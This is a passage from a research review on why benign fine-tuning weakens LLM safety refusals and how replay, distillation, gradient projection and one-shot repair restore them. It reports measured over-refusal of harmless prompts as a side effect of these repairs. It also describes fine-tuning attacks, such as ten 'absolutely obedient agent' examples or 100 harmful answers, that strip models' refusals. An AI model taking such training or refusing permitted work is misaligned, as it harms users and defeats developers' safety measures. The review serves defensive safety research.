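In other kinds of forgetting, researchers have found the same separation between having an ability and using it. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 paper on implicit inference in which Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan found that fine-tuning often leaves a capability in place but changes how the model uses it.

Zheng and colleagues' language model seemed to forget facts about invented people but could recall them after brief retraining. They call this spurious forgetting. They think of performance on a task as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. (The term is broader than safety alignment.) In their experiment, the first 150 training steps on new questions mostly undid the model's alignment with the old ones. During those steps, the updates that improved the new task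 pointed in the opposite direction from those that would have improved the old one. Later steps changed the weights in largely different directions as the model learned the new facts.

In their refusal test, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every AdvBench request until they trained it on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent. It then refused none, but training it on ten refusals brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. The obedience examples were an attack rather than benign fine-tuning, but the result shows that a model can stop refusing entirely while keeping most of what it needs to refuse.

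Zheng and colleagues locate the problem in the bottom layers of the network, whereas *When Safety Routing Breaks* locates it near the top. They found that the shifts in hidden states seemed to start in the bottom layers and accumulate on the way up. Keeping the bottom layers fixed during training raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to as much as 44%. When the bottom six layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat were fixed during the obedience training, the model answered only about 1% of harmful requests, compared with nearly all of them otherwise. Fixing a layer can show that training has to change it to do the damage, but not that the layer stores refusals. A small change near the bottom could also have its most visible effect near the top. Despite disagreeing about the layers, both papers say that the information survives.

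A dissenting study, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026), argues that models that take spoken requests still detect harmful content after benign fine-tuning but stop refusing it. It claims that fine-tuning text models, by contrast, overwrites both detection and refusal. If so, erasure would be the right explanation for safety loss in the chat models that most of this research concerns.

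Roh and colleagues didn't measure harm recognition in text models. They support the claim by citing earlier papers, including the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, which measured models' answers and not their internal states. Cao and colleagues examined 138 text models and found direct evidence against the claim.

The evidence that audio models still recognise harmful requests is also less direct than the probe results. Roh and colleagues tracked a refusal direction and found that it weakened sharply in the late layers. In one model, the signal near the output fell from about 186 to about 8 on their scale. They argue that detection survived because fine-tuning left the audio encoder unchanged, but the encoder only turns sound into features for the language model, which fine-tuning did alter. An instruction to refuse harmful requests provides better evidence, since it cut compliance on AdvBench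 to below 1% in all three audio models. This suggests that they could still tell which requests were harmful, provided that the instruction didn't make them refuse harmless ones too.

### Which version of forgetting survives

The evidence refutes the claim that benign fine-tuning erases a model's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If it did, the frozen probes should have failed, and failed worst in the most compliant models, but neither happened. The finding covers supervised fine-tuning on English data in models of up to 32 billion parameters. The retention of 0.84 on unfamiliar requests allows for a modest loss of recognition, but a loss of that size could hardly explain why a model answers nine in ten harmful requests.

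The model may have learned to recognise harmful requests during pretraining, though, so fine-tuning could still have erased what safety training added. Lee and colleagues found that pretrained models with no safety training separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as their aligned versions. The probability of ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one was 0.91 to 0.94 for the pretrained models and 0.95 to 0.98 for the aligned ones.

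Safety training seems to build something new. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds that post-training changes the direction associated with refusal, and that the pretrained model's direction works poorly in the post-trained model. Probes can't show whether benign fine-tuning erased this addition, even when refitted at the template's last token, because they might also detect the pretrained model's recognition of harm there. A better test is whether a model that has lost its refusals relearns them faster than it first learned them.

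The model's continued recognition of harmful requests doesn't rule out forgetting, either as a description of the safety loss or as its mechanism. The damage to the probe for request length suggests that some general overwriting occurs at the point where recognition has to become a refusal. But continued recognition is equally compatible with the explanation that harmless data actively teach compliance. Researchers have to change what the model trains on to distinguish between the two explanations.

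## What mixing safety examples into the training data shows

If refusals fade because the fine-tuning data contains none, adding refusal examples to that data should preserve them. But these examples can also teach a model to refuse requests it used to answer. A model that is safer after training on the mixed data may therefore have learned new refusals rather than retained its old ones.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) showed that it takes little data to teach refusals from scratch. They used LoRA to train Meta's first LLaMA model, which had no safety training, on 20,000 Alpaca instructions. Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions they checked. They then added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions to the training data, paired with safe answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, most of them refusals. As few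 as 100 examples made the model's answers less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 were enough for a large improvement. Scores on three standard question sets barely changed. With 2,000 examples, however, the model was overly cautious with more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest.

LLaMA had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the safety examples were new training for it. Qi and colleagues soon tried the same examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had already been trained to refuse and so could lose that behavior. They mixed the examples into Alpaca and into two small datasets designed as attacks. The table gives the harmfulness rate, with the number of safety examples in brackets.

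| Training data | Before | No safety examples | Fewest | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 21.8% (250) | 19.7% (500) | 22.1% (1,000) |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 72.1% (10) | 26.4% (50) | 23.0% (100) |
| 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient agent" | 0% | 87.3% | 43.3% (3) | 40.0% (5) | 13.0% (10) |

A simple ratio makes such results easier to compare:

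$$\text{share undone} = \frac{\text{plain} - \text{treated}}{\text{plain} - \text{start}}$$

Here "start" is harmful compliance before fine-tuning, "plain" is harmful compliance after ordinary fine-tuning, and "treated" is harmful compliance after fine-tuning with some protection. A value of 0 means the protection had no effect, 1 means the model ended up as safe as it began, and above 1 means it ended up safer.

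On Alpaca, safety examples undid at most $(31.8 - 19.7)/(31.8 - 5.5)$, or about 0.46, of the damage. The other two amounts of safety data undid 0.38 and 0.37. The underlying rates correspond to about 65, 72 and 73 of the 330 test requests, respectively, so the differences may be noise. Safety examples undid more of the damage from the attacks, up to 0.76 and 0.85, but there Qi and colleagues added as many safety examples as attack examples. On Alpaca, 1,000 safety examples were only about 2% of the data.

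Qi and colleagues weren't surprised that the model never returned to 5.5%. OpenAI had aligned it with RLHF, and the researchers were trying to maintain that alignment by training it to imitate a few refusals. Their examples also came from a different source than OpenAI's own safety data, so mixing them in was replay only in a loose sense.

### Replaying the original safety data

*Unforgotten Safety* offers a stricter test. Its researchers did the safety training themselves, so they could replay some of the examples that had taught Llama-2-7B to refuse. They stored 5% as many safety examples as there were examples in the user's data, which meant 250 for the maths and sentiment tasks and 500 for code. They compared six continual-learning methods, all of which start from the ordinary loss on the user's data, $L_{\text{user}}$.

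Dark Experience Replay (DER) is a form of logit distillation. It stores each safety prompt $x$ with the logits $z$ that the aligned model produced, and penalises the model for departing from them:

$$L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim \mathcal{B}}\big[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2\big]$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the store of examples and $f_\theta(x)$ are the model's current logits.

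Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores no safety examples at all. It penalises changes in the model's last hidden state, $h$, on the user's own prompts:

$$L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{user}}\big[\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{safe}}(x) \rVert^2\big]$$

Averaged Gradient Episodic Memory (A-GEM) leaves the loss alone and edits the gradient. At each step it computes the gradient on the stored refusals, $g_{\text{safe}}$, and compares it with the gradient on the user's data. If the two point in opposing directions, it removes the conflicting part:

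$$g_{\text{user}} \leftarrow g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}}^{\top} g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}\; g_{\text{safe}}$$

Refresh Learning trains on the stored refusals along with the user's data. Before each update, it takes a small, noisy step that makes the model slightly worse, to discourage rote memorisation. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from Kirkpatrick and colleagues, penalises changes to important weights. MagMax is applied after training. For each weight, it keeps either the change after safety training or the change after training on the user's data, whichever moved the weight further from its pretrained value.

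The table gives harmful compliance after fine-tuning on harmless data, with the task score in brackets.

| Method | School maths | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% (24.8) | 6.2% (95.4) | 46.4% (20.7) |
| DER | 0.5% (22.0) | 0.7% (94.4) | 0.5% (18.9) |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% (22.0) | 0.2% (87.3) | 0.0% (20.1) |
| A-GEM | 0.9% (22.6) | 1.6% (95.4) | 0.4% (20.7) |
| LwF | 2.7% (20.4) | 2.1% (94.5) | 4.3% (18.9) |
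| MagMax | 16.0% (22.8) | 2.2% (90.4) | 9.3% (14.6) |
| EWC | 44.8% (23.8) | 1.6% (92.2) | 8.7% (8.5) |

*Unforgotten Safety* does not tabulate the aligned model's own compliance rate, so we can't calculate how much of the safety loss was undone. Refresh Learning's low compliance rates could therefore come from extra safety training, because it trains directly on refusals.

That explanation is less plausible for A-GEM, which never trains the model to refuse. It only blocks the part of each update that would make the stored refusals less likely, and this was enough to keep compliance below 2%. The result fits the forgetting mechanism, but it also fits opposing training, which would weaken refusals through the same part of the update that A-GEM removes. A-GEM worked less well against data that clearly oppose refusals. When 10% of the user's examples were harmful, compliance rose to between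 6.8% and 16.6%.

LwF gives the clearest evidence that protection doesn't require training on refusals. The model saw no harmful requests during fine-tuning, yet it kept nearly all its refusals because its internal states on ordinary prompts stayed close to those of the aligned model. This suggests that much of the damage is a side effect of changes in how the model handles the user's own prompts. But the penalty also limited learning. The maths score was 20.4, compared with 24.8 after plain fine-tuning, so some of the protection may come from learning less.

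The paper reports the same three compliance rates for LwF on harmless data and on data with 10% harmful examples, so one set may be a copying error. A separate comparison gives 2.8% for harmless maths data, which supports the main result. With 20% harmful examples, compliance jumped to 55.6% under LwF, while DER held it to 3.5%. LwF keeps the model close to the old one on the user's prompts, which can't protect refusals when many of those prompts come with harmful answers.

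Two other tests in the paper provide little evidence about benign fine-tuning. The over-refusal test used training data that was 10% harmful. In that test, models trained on maths refused 14.4% of harmless prompts with DER and 3.0% with LwF. The test of smaller safety sets also appears to use that data, because its result for 250 safety examples is identical to the one reported for 10% harmful data.

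### Why EWC protected so little

On code, EWC reduced harmful compliance from 46.4% to 8.7%, but the code score fell from 20.7 to 8.5. On maths, it preserved almost all of the task score but left most of the harmful compliance in place, at 44.8%. The penalty didn't selectively block the weight changes that damage refusals in either case. The results across tasks therefore suggest that harmful compliance stayed high on maths because the penalty was poorly targeted, not because refusals don't depend on any particular weights.

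A likely weakness of EWC is that its map of important weights stays fixed during fine-tuning and treats each weight separately, although a harmful change may involve many weights at once. A-GEM recalculates the gradient at every step and considers all the weights together, and it held compliance to 0.9% on the same maths data. So the EWC result is evidence against using a fixed, weight-by-weight map, not against the idea that fine-tuning overwrites refusals. A stronger penalty might also have worked better on maths, though the code result suggests it would have hurt learning.

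*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) instead changes the earlier RLHF stage so that the model's safety reward, a score for how safe its answers are, stays high when its behaviour shifts. Mistral and Qwen models trained this way kept more of their safety reward during later fine-tuning on Alpaca. The Alpaca stage included no refusals from which the models could learn anything new, so this result is better evidence of preservation than a successful replay experiment is. It also fits the idea that flatter solutions forget less, although flatness here is relative to changes in the model's outputs, not distance in weight space.

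### Training on refusals or preserving old outputs

In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) came closest to separating the preservation of existing behaviour from new safety training. They used the same stored prompts both to train the model on safe answers and to keep its logits close to the original model's. If the original model is unsafe, training on safe answers can improve it, whereas matching its old outputs should mostly reproduce its behaviour, including its failures.

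They chose two models with opposite faults. Mistral-7B-Instruct already complied with 52.1% of harmful requests from HarmBench. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with only 5.8%, but it refused 72.4% of the harmless prompts in a sample from OR-Bench's hard set.

The store held 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests that look harmful, with helpful answers. All of them came from WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset, and not from the models' original safety training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only prompts that the original model already handled correctly. Their loss was

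$$L = L_{\text{user}} + \beta\, L_{\text{answers}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{logits}}$$

where $L_{\text{answers}}$ is the usual training loss on the stored answers and $L_{\text{logits}}$ is the squared difference from the original model's logits. Setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0 or 1 gives plain fine-tuning, training on the stored answers, distillation, or a combination of the two.

Each model trained on three harmless tasks in turn (code completion, German news summaries and science questions), with the 500 stored examples mixed into the 5,000 for each task. The table shows averages over three task orders. "Refusal examples" means training on the stored answers, although 30% of them are helpful answers to harmless requests.

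| Model and training | Harmful compliance | Share undone | Over-refusal, OR-Bench hard set | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, start | 52.1% | – | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Plain | 69.6% | 0 | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Refusal examples | 1.0% | 3.9 | 66.4% | 28.0% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 1.3 | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 3.6 | 60.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, start | 5.8% | – | 72.4% | 4.8% |
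| Plain | 38.3% | 0 | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Refusal examples | 1.2% | 1.1 | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Distillation | 4.9% | 1.0 | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 1.4% | 1.1 | 72.3% | 10.5% |

Plain fine-tuning raised Mistral's compliance with harmful requests by 17.5 points. Adding refusal examples to the training data made compliance 68.6 points lower than after plain fine-tuning, a drop 3.9 times as large as the rise. Preserving old refusals can account for at most 17.5 points of that drop. The other 51.1 points, about three quarters, must come from new safety training, because the original Mistral model answered those requests.

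Values well above 1 are therefore a sign that the treatment taught the model something new. Successful replay does not by itself prove forgetting, because the same examples would have made Mistral safer even if fine-tuning had done no damage.

Distillation undid 1.3 times the damage on Mistral, leaving the model slightly safer than it was before fine-tuning. The choice of stored prompts may explain this. The original model complied with about half of the HarmBench requests, but the store contained only harmful requests that it had refused. Training the model to match the original's outputs on those requests would reinforce the original's more cautious behaviour.

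The share undone is less informative for Llama than for Mistral. Compliance can't fall below zero, so the share can't exceed plain compliance divided by the damage, or $38.3/32.5 \approx 1.18$. Refusal examples give 1.1, which is close to that limit. For Mistral the limit is almost 4, so the effect of extra safety training is much easier to see.

### What happened to unnecessary refusals

The two methods differ more clearly in their effect on Llama's over-refusal. Plain fine-tuning reduced over-refusal on the OR-Bench prompts from 72.4% to 11.1%, so the model lost unnecessary refusals along with useful ones. Distillation kept both kinds, and the model's results on all three tests stayed close to their values before fine-tuning. Over-refusal went from 72.4% to 74.9% on OR-Bench and from 4.8% to 4.5% on XSTest, while harmful compliance went from 5.8% to 4.9%.

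The original model had answered every harmless prompt in the store, so the stored examples contained no unnecessary refusals for the model to copy. Keeping the model's outputs close to the old ones on 500 prompts still seems to have preserved its general behaviour, including its tendency to refuse unnecessarily. We would expect this if fine-tuning overwrites old behaviour and distillation prevents that overwriting.

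Refusal examples also left Llama with high over-refusal on the OR-Bench prompts, at 77.2%. But on XSTest they raised over-refusal to 24.9%, about five times the original rate, which would not have happened if the model had merely kept its old behaviour. For Mistral, they almost eliminated harmful compliance but raised over-refusal on the OR-Bench prompts from 13.0% to 66.4%.

Adding distillation to the refusal examples reduced over-refusal somewhat, but on Mistral it also raised harmful compliance from 1.0% to 7.1%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the combined method on Mistral in two task orders, this time storing equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Over-refusal on the OR-Bench prompts fell by 11 to 15 points, but harmful compliance rose by 1 to 6 points.

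None of these drawbacks appeared in the task scores. Mistral's final score for code completion was between 53.2 and 54.1 under every method, and its other task scores also stayed well above their starting points. Unlike in the one-weight toy example, the model could still learn the new tasks well with replay. But a developer who checked only harmful compliance and task performance would have missed that Mistral was refusing most of the difficult harmless requests.

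### How secure the distinction is

Adding replay changes the batches and the number of training steps, which could itself affect refusals. To check this, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran plain fine-tuning with the same batches and steps as the replay runs but excluded the stored examples from the loss. Harmful compliance was 71.2% for Mistral and 41.7% for Llama, close to the original figures. The pattern also held across three random seeds in one task order. In a smaller test with Gemma-2-9B, plain fine-tuning raised compliance from 2.1% to 15.4%, distillation brought it back to 2.1%, and refusal examples brought it to 1.2%. Over-refusal on the OR-Bench prompts was 79.0% at the start, 82.4% with distillation and 91.6% with refusal examples.

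The models' internal states give further evidence that refusal examples teach a new way of refusing. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado calculated a refusal direction for each model, the difference between its average hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts, and removed that direction while the model generated answers. This eliminated 69% of the original Llama model's refusals and 71% after distillation, but only 6% after training on refusal examples. The gap was smaller on Mistral, with 32% of refusals eliminated after distillation and 19% after refusal examples. Refusals learned from these examples might rely on another direction or layer, or the model might favour refusing so strongly that removing one direction is not enough. The test used one layer and 60 prompts.

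SafeLoRA, a method that restricts weight changes, also restored refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. It compares the aligned model's weights with those of its pretrained version to find the directions that alignment changed. If an update to a weight matrix points too far from those directions, SafeLoRA replaces it with its projection onto them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it after plain fine-tuning, without safety examples. On Llama, it lowered harmful compliance from 38.3% to 20.3%, undoing 55% of the increase caused by fine-tuning. It also raised over-refusal on the OR-Bench prompts from 11.1% to 43.7%, restoring 53% of what fine-tuning had removed. The similarity of these percentages suggests that partly returning to the aligned weights restores the model's earlier tendency to refuse harmful and harmless requests alike.

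With the same setting, SafeLoRA did not help Mistral, which complied with 72.4% of harmful requests. In one task order, projecting every update brought compliance down from 77.5% to 50.4%, about where the model had started. But the projection may also have removed much of what the model had learned, since task performance was not measured afterward.

The distillation results support forgetting, but they don't rule out opposing training. If harmless data push a model towards compliance, a penalty that holds it to its old outputs would resist that push too. The experiment shows that most of the damage can be prevented without teaching the model to be safer than it was, but not why the model would drift without the penalty.

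### Which safety examples protect

The type of safety example matters as well as the number. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, sorted the safety set from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* by whether each request was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. They then added 50 examples of one kind at a time to 20,000 Alpaca instructions. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harmfulness more than safe but compliant answers to harmful requests did, and more than either kind of answer to harmless requests.

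Spreading the refusals across categories of harm also helped when there were few of them. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average harmfulness score was 2.37 without safety examples. Adding 150 random safety examples lowered it to 1.48, while 150 refusals spread evenly across categories lowered it to 1.19. With 1,000 examples the difference was small, at 0.57 for the random set and 0.53 for the evenly spread one. Over-refusal rose with the number of examples, so careful selection is most useful to a developer who wants to add only a few.

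Bianchi and colleagues also found that safety examples phrased as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", gave less protection against instructions, such as "Write a guide to breaking into a house." A model can learn to refuse one form of request without fully extending that refusal to another.

The main experiments in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* may not involve forgetting, despite the paper's title. They appear to use the pretrained Llama-2-7B, not the chat version, so the model would have had few refusals to lose. The results are better evidence about how to teach refusals than about how to preserve them.

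Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, tested replay on models that developers had already aligned. Most developers don't release their safety data, so Fang and colleagues had each model create a substitute by writing requests on safety topics and then answering them, a technique known as generative replay. They filtered the requests for quality, removed near-duplicates, and used a guard model to find unsafe answers. The resulting examples made up 10% of the training data in each run.

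For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of the benefit came from correcting the model's mistakes. The table averages harmful compliance over five harmless tasks.

| Safety examples in the mix | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 6.28% |
| The model's own requests and answers, unedited | 5.91% |
| Requests filtered, unsafe answers removed | 4.99% |
| Requests filtered, unsafe answers replaced with refusals | 0.58% |

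Replaying only examples the model already handled well helped a little. Replacing its unsafe answers with refusals helped far more, because those examples taught it to refuse requests it used to answer. Fang and colleagues gave these difficult cases extra weight by making them half of the safety examples whenever there were enough of them.

Llama complied with 10.5% of test prompts from WildJailbreak before fine-tuning, 22.9% after plain maths training, and 0.86% when the training included the corrected examples. Adding those examples therefore lowered the rate by about 1.8 times as much as plain maths training had raised it, leaving it below its starting level. As with Mistral, a good part of the apparent protection was new safety training.

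More replay was not always better. When Fang and colleagues raised the proportion of safety examples from 10% to 30%, Llama's compliance on WildJailbreak rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. They suggest that noise in the extra data weakened the model's safety boundaries. Possibly the corrected refusals also ran out, since unsafe answers typically made up less than 10% of what the models generated. A larger mix may then have contained a smaller share of the examples that helped most. Neither explanation fits the simple prediction that more practice at refusing gives more protection.

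Poorly chosen safety data can make a model less safe. Adding examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, raised Llama's average compliance from 6.28% to 31.60%. Pham and colleagues also found that pairing the dataset's harmful requests with refusals protected better than using its own answers labelled as safe, which included many kinds of response besides refusals.

The Allen Institute for AI released the original safety data for its open model OLMo 2, which allowed a direct test of replay in the strict sense. Average compliance was 0.95% after plain fine-tuning, 0.60% with the original data mixed in, and 0.50% with the model's own corrected examples. Replay helped, but the rates were so low that there was little damage to prevent.

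A comparison in the appendix to *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* gives a better hint that earlier safety training makes replay more effective. Pham and colleagues trained the pretrained Llama-3 and its instruct version on Alpaca with the same numbers of random safety examples. With 50 examples, the harmfulness scores were 2.09 for the pretrained model and 1.28 for the instruct model. With 100, they were 1.80 and 0.83. The instruct model may have been safer to begin with, which would explain part of the gap. But doubling the safety data also lowered its score more, by 0.45 compared with 0.29 for the pretrained model. We would expect this if the refusal examples were partly reviving what the instruct model still had from its earlier safety training.

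## How quickly refusals can be retaught

In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published a way to detect memories that a person can no longer recall. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then timed how long he took to learn the same lists again. After one day, relearning took about a third less time than the first learning had. Psychologists call this reduction savings:

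$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{\text{training needed the second time}}{\text{training needed the first time}}$$

A savings score of 0 means the learner had no head start, and a score near 1 means the skill came back with almost no retraining. If no earlier learning remained, the second round of training should take as long as the first, so high savings suggest that some of it survived. The method can detect remaining learning even when ordinary tests find none. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites psychology studies that applied it to items people no longer recognised.

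Neural networks show savings too. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019), a network learned a series of tasks and kept returning to the earlier ones. The retraining an old task needed fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of the number of rounds cut it by about the same proportion.

Calculating savings requires measuring how much training it took to teach the refusals originally and how much it took to restore them, but most studies of refusals measure only the second. In the one-weight toy example, a single step restored the refusals, but a single step would also have been enough to teach them the first time, so the savings were zero.

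### How few examples are enough

*When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that refusals recover very quickly. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% in both the Llama and Qwen models. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. With the paper's recovery settings, that comes to about 10 and 35 training steps, compared with about 25 and 1,250 for the harmless fine-tuning. Recovery also used a fifth of the learning rate.

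The savings can't be calculated from these figures, because they don't show how many examples each model needed the first time. One version of each model had received 256 extra safety examples, but that is only the number the researchers used. The original models already refused more than nine in ten harmful requests, and 10 examples might have brought their compliance to 0% the first time as well. Calculating the savings as $1 - 10/256$, or 0.96, could therefore overstate them.

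Refusals also returned in models that had lost much of their general knowledge. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples cut the MMLU score of the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples from 66.5 to 30.6, close to the 25 expected from guessing. The 50 safety examples eliminated harmful compliance but raised MMLU only to 32.7. Refusal examples give no practice at exam questions, so this isn't a fair comparison of how easily the two skills recover. It does show that a model can refuse every harmful test request without regaining much of its lost knowledge.

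Ung and colleagues tested relearning by training a model on a safety task, then on an ordinary task, then on the safety task again. In the third stage, a random 5% of the original safety data nearly restored safety performance, with only a small loss on the ordinary task. For the stereotype and toxicity tasks, 5% is about 112 examples. The model still trained for 100 steps, as many as in the first stage. In separate runs with all the safety data, a small number of steps restored most of the performance. These tasks don't involve refusing requests, and Ung and colleagues did not check how well the pretrained model would have learned them from 5% of the data.

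The most extreme result comes from Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*. They wrote refusals for 256 harmful requests and used an optimisation procedure to choose the single most useful pair, a question about bypassing security checks and a two-sentence refusal. They then trained each damaged model on that pair ten times. The table gives harmful compliance for the models they had fine-tuned only on harmless data, and the share of the damage undone.

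| Model | Harmless data | Original | After fine-tuning | After one safety example | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Database queries | 1.5% | 18.5% | 0.0% | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | School maths | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% | 1.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Database queries | 23.6% | 34.5% | 17.0% | 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | School maths | 23.6% | 29.4% | 16.4% | 2.2 |
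| Mistral-7B | Dialogue summaries | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Database queries | 12.1% | 27.0% | 9.7% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | School maths | 12.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dialogue summaries | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% | 1.1 |

The repair changed scores on the new tasks by at most 0.3 points. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on database queries also recovered, from 12.4% to 0.0%, though OpenAI's service required at least ten examples.

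In every row, the model ended up safer than it was originally. Mistral had complied with almost a quarter of the harmful requests from the start, so the single example taught it some new refusals as well as restoring lost ones.

Zhang and colleagues also repaired models they had deliberately trained on 100 harmful answers. Those models complied with 95.5% to 98.8% of harmful requests, and the same example reduced this to 0.0% for Llama, 16.4% for Mistral and 10.0% for Qwen. These rates are close to those after harmless fine-tuning, although the damage was far greater. If the example mainly restored refusals the models had already learned, heavier damage should have left less to restore. It looks more as if the example itself determines how cautious a model becomes. Giving the same example to the undamaged models would test this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

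A sample reply also suggests that the repaired model learned a new stock refusal, at least for one request. A Llama model trained on maths and harmful answers gave instructions for making a pipe bomb. After the repair, it refused and told the user to follow safety guidelines, nearly the wording of the training example. The original model had instead explained that such devices are illegal and dangerous.

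Zhang and colleagues' explanation for the speed doesn't require the model to have retained anything. They compared the gradient from one general refusal with the average gradient over all 256. For the chosen type of example, the main directions of the two overlapped by 0.85 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. One refusal therefore pushes the weights in much the same direction as the whole set. If the same is true of a model without safety training, refusal would be quick to teach the first time too, but they measured the overlap only in models that developers had already aligned.

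### Models that never learned to refuse

A proper test of savings would start with two copies of one pretrained model. One would get safety training followed by harmless fine-tuning, and the other only the harmless fine-tuning. Researchers would then give both the same refusal examples and count how many each needed to reach the same level of harmful compliance:

$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{trained before}}}{n_{\text{never trained}}}$$

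The second copy needs the harmless fine-tuning because this training teaches the model to follow instructions, which could itself make refusals easier or harder to learn. None of the recovery experiments includes this comparison.

Studies of models without safety training give only a rough idea of how many examples it takes to teach refusals the first time. Bianchi and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000 safety examples for a large improvement in the first LLaMA model, far more than the 10 or 50 in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. But they mixed those examples with 20,000 ordinary instructions that taught the model to answer, while a repair that trains on refusals alone has no such opposing examples. The two studies also used different models and measures, so the ratio of their numbers is not a meaningful estimate of how many examples earlier safety training saves.

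Other work suggests that a pretrained model may need very little teaching to refuse unsafe requests. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained four pretrained models on answers without the instructions that had prompted them. When the answers included refusals that explained a safety policy, the models learned to reject unsafe requests at rates approaching those of models trained on requests and answers together. The training never paired a harmful request with a refusal, so the models must have connected the two largely through what they had learned in pretraining. Even without any change to the weights, four sample answers in the prompt, one of them a refusal, enabled the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to handle unsafe requests.

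A refusal about security checks contains no information about drugs or fraud, so the model's ability to refuse those requests must come from somewhere else. It could come from the earlier safety training, but it could also come from pretraining, since pretrained models can already tell most harmful requests from harmless ones. The model may only need to learn to refuse the harmful ones. This possibility weakens what might otherwise be the best argument from the one-example result that the safety training was retained.

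Some pretrained models already refuse harmful requests without any examples. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to the pretrained versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average the models refused 48% of them, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the pretrained models were not refusing at random. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) had stated that pretrained models do not refuse harmful requests, although it found that their internal states already expressed the direction that governs refusal in chat models.

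The pretraining text may explain some of these refusals. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT, whose refusals were by then common on the web, and developers increasingly filter pretraining text or add model-written examples. LLaMA 1 was trained on text almost entirely older than ChatGPT, yet it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were often short and blunt, and in some it replied that it did not understand the request. Kissane and colleagues counted refusals by matching phrases, which can count a failure to understand as a safety refusal.

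Refusal rates also depend heavily on the prompt. Pythia 12B, an older model with publicly documented training data, refused 13% of harmful requests under a plain prompt. With a system prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, although in many of these refusals it also said it lacked the ability to help. If a single sentence can make a model refuse, it would probably not need many training examples to learn to refuse. Then both numbers in the savings formula could be small, and relearning could be very fast even with little or no savings.

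### Restoring refusals without new examples

*When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that starting the answers of fine-tuned Llama models with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" sharply reduced harmful compliance. This involved no further training, so the models cannot have relearned to refuse from new examples.

Starting a model's answer with a refusal also reduces harmful answers in models with no safety training, so the drop alone is weak evidence that a fine-tuned model has retained its safety training. Even the short opening "I apologize" cut harmful answers by about four fifths in the two pretrained models that Qi and colleagues tested.

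Two of the fine-tuned versions had the same 100 harmless examples and the same opening, but different amounts of extra safety training. The opening removed 59% of the harmful compliance in the version with 256 extra safety examples, less than in the pretrained models, but 96% in the version with 10,000. The version with more refusal training seems to have kept more of it, even though that training had not prevented most of the loss. It might have kept only something fairly shallow, such as a habit of finishing a refusal once one has begun.

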